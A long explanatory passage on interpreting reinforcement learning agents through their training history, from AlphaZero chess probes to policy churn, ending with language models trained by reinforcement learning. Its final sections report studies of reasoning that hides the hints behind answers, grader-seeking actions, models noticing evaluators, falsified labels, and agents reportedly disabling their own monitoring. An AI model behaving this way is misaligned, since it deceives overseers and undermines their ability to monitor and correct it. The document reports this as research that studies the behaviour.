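$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the true value in position $m$, $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose the true values in three positions are 0, 1 and 2, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5, compared with 2 for always predicting the average, so $r^2$ is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

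McGrath and colleagues call the grid of scores for one concept a what-when-where plot. It shows what the network learned, when in training it learned it, and in which layers. These scores are invented to illustrate how to read such a plot.

| Layer | Step 10,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The row for layer 10 shows that the information became readable mostly between steps 10,000 and 50,000. The last column shows that the trained network computes it somewhere between layers 1 and 10. By layer 20 it is harder to read, either because the network has discarded it or because it is stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

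The researchers limited how many of a layer's numbers each probe could use, so a low score may also mean that the information was spread across too many of them. They point out that a high score shows only a correlation. The network may be using something that usually accompanies the concept.

### Material first, king safety later

Many concepts started becoming readable around step 32,000, 3% of the way through training. Stockfish's overall score for a position was very hard to read until about step 16,000. By step 64,000, probes could predict it with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, and the improvement levelled off at about step 128,000.

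To find out which concepts went along with AlphaZero's forecasts of who will win, the researchers tried to predict its value function at each checkpoint from a few of them:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w^\top c + b)$$

Here $c$ is the list of concept values, and tanh keeps the answer between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's own forecasts. The weights $w$ show how strongly each concept predicts the forecast. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to predict the forecast at about step 16,000. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from about step 32,000. In a similar regression on piece counts alone, the worth of each type of piece came close to its conventional value after about 128,000 steps.

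AlphaZero's opening moves changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, its network gave roughly equal probability to all 20 possible first moves. Within about the next 10,000 steps, it adopted a standard first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares. By step 60,000, it gave four standard replies to that move a combined probability of 80%, up from 20% at the start.

Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, looked at 100 games between each pair of successive versions and gave a similar account. The version from step 16,000 often lost material in exchanges because it misjudged what the pieces were worth. The version from step 32,000 had a solid grasp of material but underestimated attacks on its king, and later versions judged more accurately which attacks would succeed. Kramnik was judging how the versions played,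 so his account supports the other results without depending on the probes.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, the researchers had successive versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quieter ones. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero gained about 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quieter ones. By step 128,000, it had gained another 152 and 123. The differences between the two kinds of opening are small, and the researchers call them circumstantial evidence.

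### What changes from run to run

When McGrath and colleagues probed a second training run with a different seed, the plots matched those from the first, so the order of learning was not specific to one run. The order may still depend on the training settings, and the researchers note that the timing certainly does. For example, standard openings would appear earlier or later if the program updated the network that plays its practice games more or less often.

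Some of AlphaZero's choices did differ between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. The table shows the probabilities that four fully trained networks assigned to these replies.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

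According to the researchers, the two replies do not differ much in theory. Someone who studied only the first network could easily have concluded that training leads to the pawn move.

Human chess openings also developed differently from AlphaZero's. AlphaZero started training with every first move about equally likely and then narrowed its choices, whereas almost all recorded human games before 1800 began with the same move, and players added alternatives over the following centuries.

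In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) repeated the approach with much smaller agents, which other research groups have the resources to train. One agent played on a 4-by-5 board and the other on a 6-by-6 board. They probed both agents for four concepts, using positions from games between the agents' own checkpoints because no collection of expert games exists for such boards.

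On the smaller board, concepts became detectable in an order similar to AlphaZero's. Probes could first detect when the agent had a material advantage, then when it was threatening the opponent's queen (after about 30 rounds of training), and then when a checkmate was available (after about 50). All the scores stopped rising after about 100 rounds. Probes never became good at detecting when the agent was in check, even though it drew almost all of its games, which is the result of perfect play on that board. A linear probe may therefore fail to find a concept in a good agent even when that concept seems essential to people.

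The results from the larger board are harder to compare because probes could detect both material advantage and available checkmates before training began. Hammersborg and Strümke think this is because the network is larger and has connections that carry the input forward past some layers. Probes can therefore detect a concept in a network that has learned nothing, so researchers need to probe an untrained network before claiming to know when a concept was learned.

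### When the Sokoban agent began to plan

Bush and colleagues asked when the Sokoban agent's plans appeared and whether behaviour that looks like planning appeared at the same time. Training lasted 250 million moves, and they saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million. The concepts they probed for describe what the agent will do later, which changes as the agent learns, so they had to record new games and train new probes for every checkpoint.

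At each checkpoint, they compared how well the probes could read the agent's plans with how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve only with five steps of extra time before its first move. The two measurements rose together, and the agent didn't reliably benefit from the extra time until its plans were fairly well formed. This was true in all three layers.

The researchers also compared the agent's plans at the start and end of the extra time. The checkpoints whose plans improved most during the wait also solved the most extra levels, as we'd expect if the agent was using the time to work on its plans.

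The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all 50 checkpoints come from one run and many skills improve together early in training. An untrained agent also moves almost at random, so no probe could predict its moves well. Part of the rise in the scores may only mean that the agent became more predictable. The evidence that the plans cause behaviour comes from Bush and colleagues' interventions on the finished agent.

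The equivalent evidence from ForageWorld is weaker. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that planning develops gradually, partly on the basis that the agents' actions became less random and less like those of a simple greedy baseline during training. An agent that improved without planning could show the same changes.

### Attention to the paddle in Pong

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, tracked which objects on the screen affected an agent's network as it learned Pong. "Attention" here means how much an object contributes to the network's activity. To measure it, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides the credit for it among the neurons of the layer before:

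$$C_{j \to i} = C_j \cdot \frac{a_i \max(0, w_{ij})}{\sum_k a_k \max(0, w_{kj})}$$

where $C_j$ is the credit that neuron $j$ has received, $C_{j \to i}$ is the part of it that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer before, $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two. Negative weights count as zero, and a neuron's total credit is the sum of all the parts it gets. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a third that has a credit of 1, they get 0.75 and 0.25. Repeating this back to the screen gives each pixel a share, and the researchers combined the shares of the pixels in each object.

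Researchers trained agents on three versions of Pong: the ordinary game, one with an extra ball that earned nothing, and one with an extra ball that earned a point whenever the agent hit it. They then tested 50 agents per version on 100 situations in which two balls arrived at once, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. How an agent divided its attention between the balls matched how it divided its hits. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some attention and sometimes hit it.

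During training, the successful agents went through similar phases in all three versions. Attention to the agent's own paddle appeared late, at about the same time as a marked rise in the score. This makes sense, since an agent that tracks only the ball can't tell how far it needs to move. But the researchers identified the periods of improvement by eye, and they didn't test whether the score would still rise if the agent were kept from developing attention to its paddle. The new attention may have improved the score, or some other change in the network may have caused both.

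In a follow-up study, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, members of the same group measured every checkpoint on the same set of screens, as McGrath and colleagues had done with chess positions. Using the same screens also answers a common criticism of saliency maps, that they may mostly highlight the edges in a picture. The edges are the same at every checkpoint, so they can't explain a change during training.

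### What the last checkpoint leaves out

A finished network can't show the order in which the agent learned things, what it learned and later dropped, or why training led to this solution and not another.

Direct evidence about the order of learning comes from AlphaZero, the small chess agent and Pong. The return is a poor substitute for this evidence because it combines everything the agent does into one number. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* described agents by simple rules. In one of its examples, the rules for loading an item applied increasingly often during training, while those for moving hardly changed.

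There is less evidence that agents drop things they have learned, and the clearest example involves a move rather than a concept. After both sides advanced their king's pawns, AlphaZero's network quickly learned two good second moves for White, advancing the queen's pawn or bringing out a knight. It then dropped the pawn move almost as quickly as it had learned it. The finished network favors the knight move but does not show that it once favored the pawn move too.

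Nothing as clear exists for concepts inside the network. The nearest case in AlphaZero is imbalance, a Stockfish score that compares the types of pieces each side has. Probes read it well from the early layers of the trained network but poorly from the later ones. McGrath and colleagues say in one place that this drop across layers appears after 100,000 steps and in another that it is there throughout training. Either way, the finished network still contains the information, and probing every layer would reveal it.

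*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports something similar to disappearing concepts in a language model. It ranked the model's internal features by importance at successive checkpoints. Under reinforcement learning, many features moved in or out of the top ranks from one checkpoint to the next. The ranking stayed fairly stable under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. However, a feature that has left the top ranks may still affect the model's output.

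Why training produced one solution rather than another is the hardest thing to establish. The Ruy Lopez results show that training runs can reach different solutions, but not why the second run came to favour the knight move. Agents trained on the same version of Pong, with two valuable balls, also differed in how the score displayed on the screen affected which ball they chose. Some mostly played the first ball until their own score came close to the 41 points that end the game, then switched to the second. Others chose according to whether the opponent had more or fewer than ten points.

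Checkpoints can show when two runs began to differ, but to find the cause, researchers have to change one thing and train again. Researchers did this with CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. Similar experiments on early training have shown that its effects can last.

### Lasting effects of early training

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, but deliberately overtrained it on its first experiences. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated its network 100,000 times on those points alone, then let training continue as usual. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more steps of experience.

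The agent might have failed because a bad policy collects bad data, or because its network could no longer learn from good data. To find out which, the researchers took an agent that was failing because it updated its network nine times per step, and trained a fresh network with the same settings on all the experience it had collected. The fresh network improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough and the problem was in the old network.

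This suggested fixing the problem by periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers to random weights while keeping the stored experience. Resets raised typical scores by 26% to 34% with three algorithms, but not every task benefited. In one running task where the agent already did well, resets only caused brief drops in performance.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for changes inside the network that could explain this kind of damage. They scored each neuron by its average activity relative to the rest of its layer:

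$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ on input $x$ and $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. If four neurons have average activities of 0, 1, 2 and 5, the layer's average is 2 and their scores are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a small threshold, such as 0.1, so only the first would count.

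In the agents studied, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, and neurons that became dormant mostly stayed dormant. An image classifier had fewer dormant neurons as training went on, unless the researchers kept shuffling the correct labels. Each shuffle then caused a jump in dormant neurons.

Deep reinforcement learning agents learn to predict targets based partly on their own value estimates, so the targets keep changing during training. To test whether this causes neurons to become dormant, Sokar and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of recorded experience. The number of dormant neurons still rose, but it fell when they also fixed the targets. The changing targets therefore seem to matter more than the changing experience.

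A network with many dormant neurons may play well and still be bad at learning. The researchers took one such network and trained it to copy a strong agent. Its performance got worse, while a new network given the same training kept improving. The two networks differed in more than their dormant neurons, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that dormancy caused the difference. Resetting only the dormant neurons during training improved the agents' scores, which is better evidence that dormancy hinders learning.

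In newer network designs, a neuron's activity may not show how well it can learn. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that the two often don't match in a more modern network, so resetting neurons according to their activity failed to restore that network's ability to learn.

### Does the history matter once training is over?

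There is a strong argument that we can understand an agent without knowing its training history. Once training stops, an agent's choice of action depends only on its weights, its current input and anything it remembers from earlier in the episode, so two agents with identical weights would behave identically however they were trained. We can find out how AlphaZero will answer the Ruy Lopez by giving the finished network the position and reading off the move probabilities. Sokar and colleagues' agents performed just as well after their dormant neurons were removed, so the agents didn't need what that part of their history had left behind. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues used only a finished network to predict behaviour that nobody had seen.

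The argument mostly holds even for an agent that will keep learning. What it learns next depends on its current weights, its stored experience, the state of the training algorithm and what happens to it from now on. The damage to Nikishin and colleagues' overtrained agent was in its weights. Watching a network play may not reveal such damage, but trying to teach it something new would, and neither test requires old checkpoints.

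However, the same reasoning would make all interpretability research unnecessary, since the weights already determine everything the agent does. People want explanations because they can't test an agent in every situation, and knowing its history might help them choose which situations to test. For instance, someone who knew that AlphaZero learned about material well before king safety would test a lightly trained chess agent on positions where winning a piece exposes its king.

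Often, though, the useful part of the history is what the agent trained on, not how its network changed. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, and anyone could learn that by looking at the levels, without saving a checkpoint.

Training history matters more for predicting agents that nobody has trained yet. You can't tell from the final weights of one AlphaZero run that another run would probably learn the same concepts in the same order but might prefer a different reply to the Ruy Lopez. Whether training history also helps people predict a finished agent's behavior is unknown, because none of these studies compared predictions made with the checkpoints to predictions made from the final network alone.

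## Why is it hard to follow an agent through training?

The mix of states an agent visits changes as it learns, so a score measured on the agent's own play can change a lot between checkpoints even if nothing relevant inside the network has changed.

Suppose a linear probe predicts from a Door Key agent's network whether the agent holds the key. At every checkpoint, the probe is correct in 70% of the states where the agent holds the key and 90% of the states where it doesn't. The agent holds the key in 2% of the states it meets early in training and 50% of those it meets late in training. The table shows the results if researchers test the probe on 1,000 states from the agent's own play.

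| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| States with the key | 20 | 500 |
| Correct "yes" answers | 14 | 350 |
| States without the key | 980 | 500 |
| Wrong "yes" answers | 98 | 50 |
| Precision (share of "yes" answers that are right) | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 89.6% | 80% |

The network represents the key equally well at both stages, but someone who plotted precision would think the agent had learned the concept during training, and someone who plotted accuracy would think it had partly lost it. Macro F1, the score Bush and colleagues used for their Sokoban probes, would rise from 0.58 to 0.80 in this example, so some of the improvement they measured during training could come from changes in what the agent was doing.

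### Fixed test sets and balanced scores

One remedy is to test every checkpoint on the same states, as McGrath and colleagues did with positions from human chess games. But any choice of states favours some checkpoints over others. States from a trained Door Key agent include many open doors, which an early agent has rarely encountered. States from an early agent include few of the situations that matter later. Giving every possible state equal weight avoids favouring the states one agent tends to visit, but it's practical only in small environments and includes states that no competent agent would enter.

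A fixed set also can't provide fixed labels for concepts about the agent's future behaviour, such as the box pushes in Sokoban.

Another remedy is to average the probe's two success rates, which gives (70% + 90%) / 2 = 80% at both stages. This balanced score doesn't depend on how often the agent holds the key, but the early result is much less certain. The early 70% comes from only 20 states, so its standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the 500 states in the later stage.

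The two rates can also change even if the network stays the same. Early in training, the agent may hold the key mostly near the place where it found it, and later mostly near the door. If the probe works better near the door, its success rate will rise. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing similar states from each stage, but they then have to decide which differences between states matter.

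### Information that moves inside the network

A probe trained at one checkpoint may also fail at the next because the network stores the same information differently. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and the first rises when the agent is holding the key. If further training changes the network so that the second number rises instead, the old probe will do no better than guessing. A new probe trained on the later checkpoint would work as well as the old one did.

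The clearest measurements come from language models. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, and Dingeto recovered it by fitting a formula that translated between the old and new activity on the same inputs, without using concept labels. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) similarly found that retraining probes after fine-tuning recovered most of their lost performance. Game agents may drift more or less than these models.

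Retraining the probe at every checkpoint avoids treating information as lost when it has only moved within the network, but it can hide a change in which signal the probe uses. An early network might encode that the key is no longer on the grid, while a later one might store a record that the agent picked it up. Both signals predict "holds the key", so the probe's score could stay the same after the network replaced one with the other.

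### Policies that change with every update

An agent's actions can change surprisingly fast. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much a policy $\pi$ differs from the next policy $\pi'$ in a state $s$:

$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)|$$

The study covered deep Q-networks and similar agents, for which $W$ is 1 if the preferred action changes and 0 if it doesn't. If two actions have estimated values of 0.90 and 0.89, raising the second to 0.91 is enough to make $W$ equal 1. The average of $W$ over many states is the share of states in which the agent's preferred action changed.

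Across 15 Atari games, a single training update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for another with a very different design. When more than 50 specialists were asked how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, their median guess was 1,000. A deep Q-network goes through about 10 million updates, so its preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Since these games have at most 18 actions, the agent must keep returning to actions it had dropped.

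To look for the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues continued training partly trained agents on a fixed distribution of data. The churn continued, and replacing the agent's changing targets with actual returns didn't stop it. It dropped sharply only when they switched from a deep network to a linear function. They think churn comes from combining noisy updates with a network in which every update can affect every state. An update based on 32 recorded moves can therefore change the agent's choices in situations that have little to do with those moves.

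Much of this churn makes no difference to the return. In an open grid, going up and then left leads to the same square as going left and then up. Churn can even help the agent learn by making it try different actions. When the researchers removed both churn and deliberate random moves from the agent's behaviour during training, performance often collapsed.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) extended this work to other algorithms, including proximal policy optimization. It describes a cycle in which unintended changes to the value estimates distort the next policy update, and unintended changes to the policy distort later value updates. Penalising the network for changing its outputs on a separate batch of states reduced churn and improved learning in a range of tasks. It might also make agents easier to follow, but that was not the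 aim of the experiments.

An explanation of one action may therefore be out of date after a single update. Broader descriptions could last longer, since an agent can keep changing its route to the key and still fetch it.

### More seeds, more probes

Following one training run closely may reveal little about the next. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, compares itself to a biology lab with "a single rat" and asks whether its analysis would hold for any other checkpoint. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that didn't overlap. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a behavioural effect was positive in two runs and negative in a third, although all three used the same reward.

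It is also hard to compare the representations of agents from different training runs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that how similar these representations are across seeds can depend on which policies the agents learned. Two networks may have different representations because they learned the same behaviour in different ways, or because they behave differently.

The obvious answer is to measure more checkpoints in more runs, but the work multiplies quickly. Training a probe for each of the 116 chess concepts that McGrath and colleagues wrote themselves, in all 20 layers and at all 1,000 checkpoints, would take

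$$116 \times 20 \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}320{,}000 \text{ probes}$$

At one second per probe, that takes about 27 days on one machine, and each additional seed adds another 27 days. In chess, nearly all of this is machine time. Methods that need a person at each step scale much worse. For example, spending one minute on each of the 96 channels in Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network, at 1,000 checkpoints, would take a person 1,600 hours.

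Using fewer checkpoints takes fewer resources but can miss short stages. If McGrath and colleagues had saved AlphaZero only every 50,000 steps, the network would already have adopted its standard first move by the first checkpoint after the start.

### When has an agent converged?

A policy can keep changing after its return levels off, or settle before then. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, a study from July 2026, found signs of both by describing policies with logical rules. The researchers record a checkpoint's play and translate each state into facts that people have defined, such as "a shelf ready for delivery is one square north". A program then searches for the shortest set of rules linking those facts to the agent's actions. Under one such rule, a warehouse robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at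 most one square to the north.

The study calculates four measures from these rules:

- **Activation rate:** of the times the agent took an action, the share in which the rules recommended it.
- **Feature coverage:** how much of the rules' conditions a particular fact makes up.
- **Syntactic distance:** how far two sets of rules differ in their wording.
- **Semantic distance:** how far two sets of rules differ in the actions they recommend in the same states.

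If $A$ and $B$ are the actions that two sets of rules recommend in a state, the semantic distance is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one set recommends going forward or turning left, and the other recommends only going forward, the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

The distances between the agents' rules kept changing, which is evidence that the policies did too. The activation rate of the warehouse policies levelled off before the return did, which suggests that those policies settled early.

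This evidence is indirect because the rules describe the agents only roughly. In the warehouse, the activation rate rose from about 8% to just under 30%, so the final rules still missed most of the agents' actions. The rules could change because the part of the policy they capture has changed, or just because they fit noisy data differently. The activation rate also doesn't penalise rules for recommending actions the agent didn't take, so a set of rules that recommended every action in every state would score 100%, although the program that learns the rules is designed to prevent this.

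Shifting data affects these measures too, because each checkpoint's rules come from its own play. For example, the agent whose landmarks often lay almost on a horizontal line nearly stopped moving up or down, and its activation rate for those moves fell to zero.

Schaul and colleagues found that late in training on Pong, when the agent's score was no longer changing, each update still changed its preferred action in about 5% of states. Someone who explains an agent's behaviour by analysing its last checkpoint should therefore check whether the explanation also holds for the checkpoints just before it.

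### Stages in a small maze

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tried to predict how a policy changes during training. They used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies how learning depends on the many different settings of a model's weights that work equally well. For an idealised learner, they proved that the preferred policy is approximately the one with the lowest value of

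$$F = nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the amount of experience and $G$ is the policy's regret, or shortfall in return. The complexity $\lambda$ is lower when more of the nearby weight settings give nearly the same return.

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.2 and a complexity of 30, while a better one has no regret but a complexity of 130. After 1,000 episodes, $F$ is about 407 for the simple policy and 898 for the better one, so the learner prefers the simple one. After 10,000 episodes, $F$ is about 2,276 for the simple policy and 1,197 for the better one, so the learner now prefers the better one. The theory therefore predicts sudden switches from simple policies to more complex ones that earn more.

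The researchers tested this on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an empty 11-by-11 grid. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in about 40% of training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse typically went through three stages:

| Stage | Behaviour | Average estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
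| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The researchers averaged 25 runs, using settings chosen because those settings most often produced all three stages. Regret fell quickly at each transition while estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicted. Under other settings, some runs went directly from the first stage to the third, and in one case this depended on the seed.

In the last stage, estimated complexity gradually fell in every run although the policy hardly changed. The network seems to have come to produce the same behaviour in simpler ways. An explanation of how the network works could therefore go out of date even after its return and its actions have both converged.

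The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the policy's exact return and inspect its choices in every state. This removed the problem of shifting data, but it wouldn't be possible in most games. They also haven't shown how closely ordinary training follows their idealised learner. The complexity estimate can show that something has changed, but not what the agent learned. To describe the stages, Elliott and colleagues looked at the policy itself. They suggest that separate estimates for each layer could reveal changes that the policy doesn't show.

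### Drawing the changes to the weights

*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) instead shows people which parts of the network change. It draws the network as circles joined by lines, with thicker lines for weights that changed more. A second network uses these changes to predict how much a training task will improve the agent's return, and a third picks out the changes that matter most. The predictions help choose which tasks the agent practises next.

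The researchers tested the method on simulated household chores, such as heating an egg in a microwave, which they broke into smaller tasks. The drawings showed that opening the microwave and taking an apple out of it relied on overlapping parts of the network. As training went on, the agent practised finding and picking up objects less, and skills such as cleaning and heating them more.

The agent completed 80% of the chores, compared with 4% for ordinary proximal policy optimization. Much of that gain may come from a better choice of practice tasks, whether or not the drawings explain anything. A more informative comparison replaced only the part that picks out important updates. Success fell to 64% with one existing method and 52% with another. Adding REVEAL-IT to three learning algorithms on six standard control tasks improved the score in 11 of 18 comparisons, with 10% to 20% less training.

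These results show how well the agent learned, but Ao and colleagues did not test whether the drawings helped people understand it. A thick line shows that a weight changed a lot, but a person still has to work out what the change did. The network that selects the important lines is also hard to interpret.

### What people see when they watch an agent learn

*Can you see how I learn?* examined what people infer about an agent's learning from its behaviour alone. The researchers first interviewed nine people as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake, then sorted their comments into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

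They then showed 34 people a cleaning robot learning to move around a room and a robot arm learning to push medicine across a table. Each person watched clips from the early, middle and late parts of training for both robots and answered one question per theme after each clip, giving 816 responses in total. The clips condensed the cleaning robot's 10,000 practice episodes into 94 seconds of video, recorded from checkpoints 500 episodes apart.

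People were fairly good at seeing progress. Their ratings rose over time for both robots. They rated the cleaning robot as learning faster at first and the arm as faster later, which matched the robots' reward curves. Comments that a robot lacked knowledge almost disappeared by the last clips.

Participants' explanations of that progress were less reliable. One person in the interviews thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. A person in the larger study thought a cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants to learn where the obstacles were. The robot actually used a table of action values, which it adjusted after each move.

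The researchers sorted these beliefs by theme but did not score them for correctness, so the study can't show how often people are wrong. The questions asked what goals and knowledge the robot had, which may have encouraged human-like explanations. Even so, people explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning mechanisms in only eight cases, although everyone had received an introduction to reinforcement learning beforehand.

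## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning raise the same difficulties?

A language model trained by reinforcement learning fits the same definitions as the Door Key agent. The state is the text so far, each action adds a piece of text, and a grader, usually a program or another model, supplies the reward. In a coding task, the reward might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, regardless of the steps the model took.

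The starting point is very different, though. The Door Key agent starts with random weights, so it has to form any concept of a key during training. A language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, and it can discuss keys, promises and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so researchers have a much better idea of which concepts to look for. But finding a concept in the trained model shows little about what reinforcement learning did, because the concept was probably there beforehand.

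Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If that text accurately reflected how a model reached its decision, people could learn the model's reasons by reading it.

### How often does the reasoning name the real cause?

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer, researchers introduce a known cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again with a hint that a Stanford professor favours a different option, which they pick at random. They count only the cases where the model switches to that option, since the hint probably caused the switch. If a model switches on 200 questions and its reasoning mentions the professor on 50 of them, it acknowledges the hint 25% of the time.

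In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and found faithfulness as low as 25% for some types of hint, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). The 2026 paper tested open-weight models and found that they acknowledged hints in 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) found even larger gaps in three models. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning and none of its answers. The other two did so in 97.8% of their reasoning and about 3% and 5% of their answers. People who see only these models' answers would miss nearly all of the hints' influence.

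These comparisons between reasoning and answers rely on keyword searches, and a model can mention a hint that had no effect on it. More elaborate scoring doesn't reliably show whether the reasoning is faithful either. *Lie to Me* used two automatic scorers, one of which rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and the other 82.6%. Their ratings differed most, by 43 percentage points, for hints that invite the model to agree with the user.

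*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to recall a fact that supports the professor's option, and the answer might then depend on that fact. An explanation that omits the hint therefore isn't necessarily false, but a reader still won't learn from it that the model would have answered differently without the hint. The study also used ordinary chat models with three to eight billion weights, so its results may not carry over to models that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning.

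Planted hints also can't show whether a model's written reasoning reveals causes that nobody thought to plant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined two checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3. In tests designed to reveal whether a model aims to please its grader, the checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any written mention of the grader. The paper also cites an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

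Models may also write their reasoning partly for the people reading it. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* describes a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in which the model wrote a greeting to the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Such reasoning can still help researchers interpret test results. In Apollo's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

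Written reasoning is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but someone has to test them. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for some misconduct by its agents (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

### Reading 6,400 games of Diplomacy

Even if the reasoning were faithful, there would be too much of it to read. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the language model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. They compared a run that improved with one that stalled. Each run had 25 batches of 128 games, for a total of 6,400 games across both runs, and the training cost about $30,000. Each game is about 50,000 tokens long. At 250 words a minute and three quarters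 of a word per token, reading all the games would take about 16,000 hours.

The training algorithm compares each game with 15 others that started under the same conditions. If $R_i$ is the return of game $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j$$

If the average return is 3 and the agent earns 5 in one game, that game has an advantage of 2, and training makes the agent's choices in it more likely, including those that contributed nothing to the result. The agent earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained, lost 1 for each it lost, and earned 0.02 for each message it sent during the movement phases. Fifty messages were therefore worth as much as the basic reward for gaining a supply centre.

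The researchers used two automated methods to look for changes in how the agent played. In the first, they fed the transcripts to a different language model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into features. They looked for features that became more or less active in the agent's text from batch to batch. A language model then described these features and grouped similar ones. One group tracked the agent's habit of writing like Napoleon. In the second method, language models summarised each game, then each batch, and then proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

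Three developers who built the Diplomacy environment judged whether each hypothesis was worth exploring and easy to apply. The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses helped a language model, and afterwards 32 people, tell which of two short passages came from later in training.

| Source of hypotheses | Experts: worth exploring | Experts: easy to apply | Passed the automated test | Raised people's accuracy |
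|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
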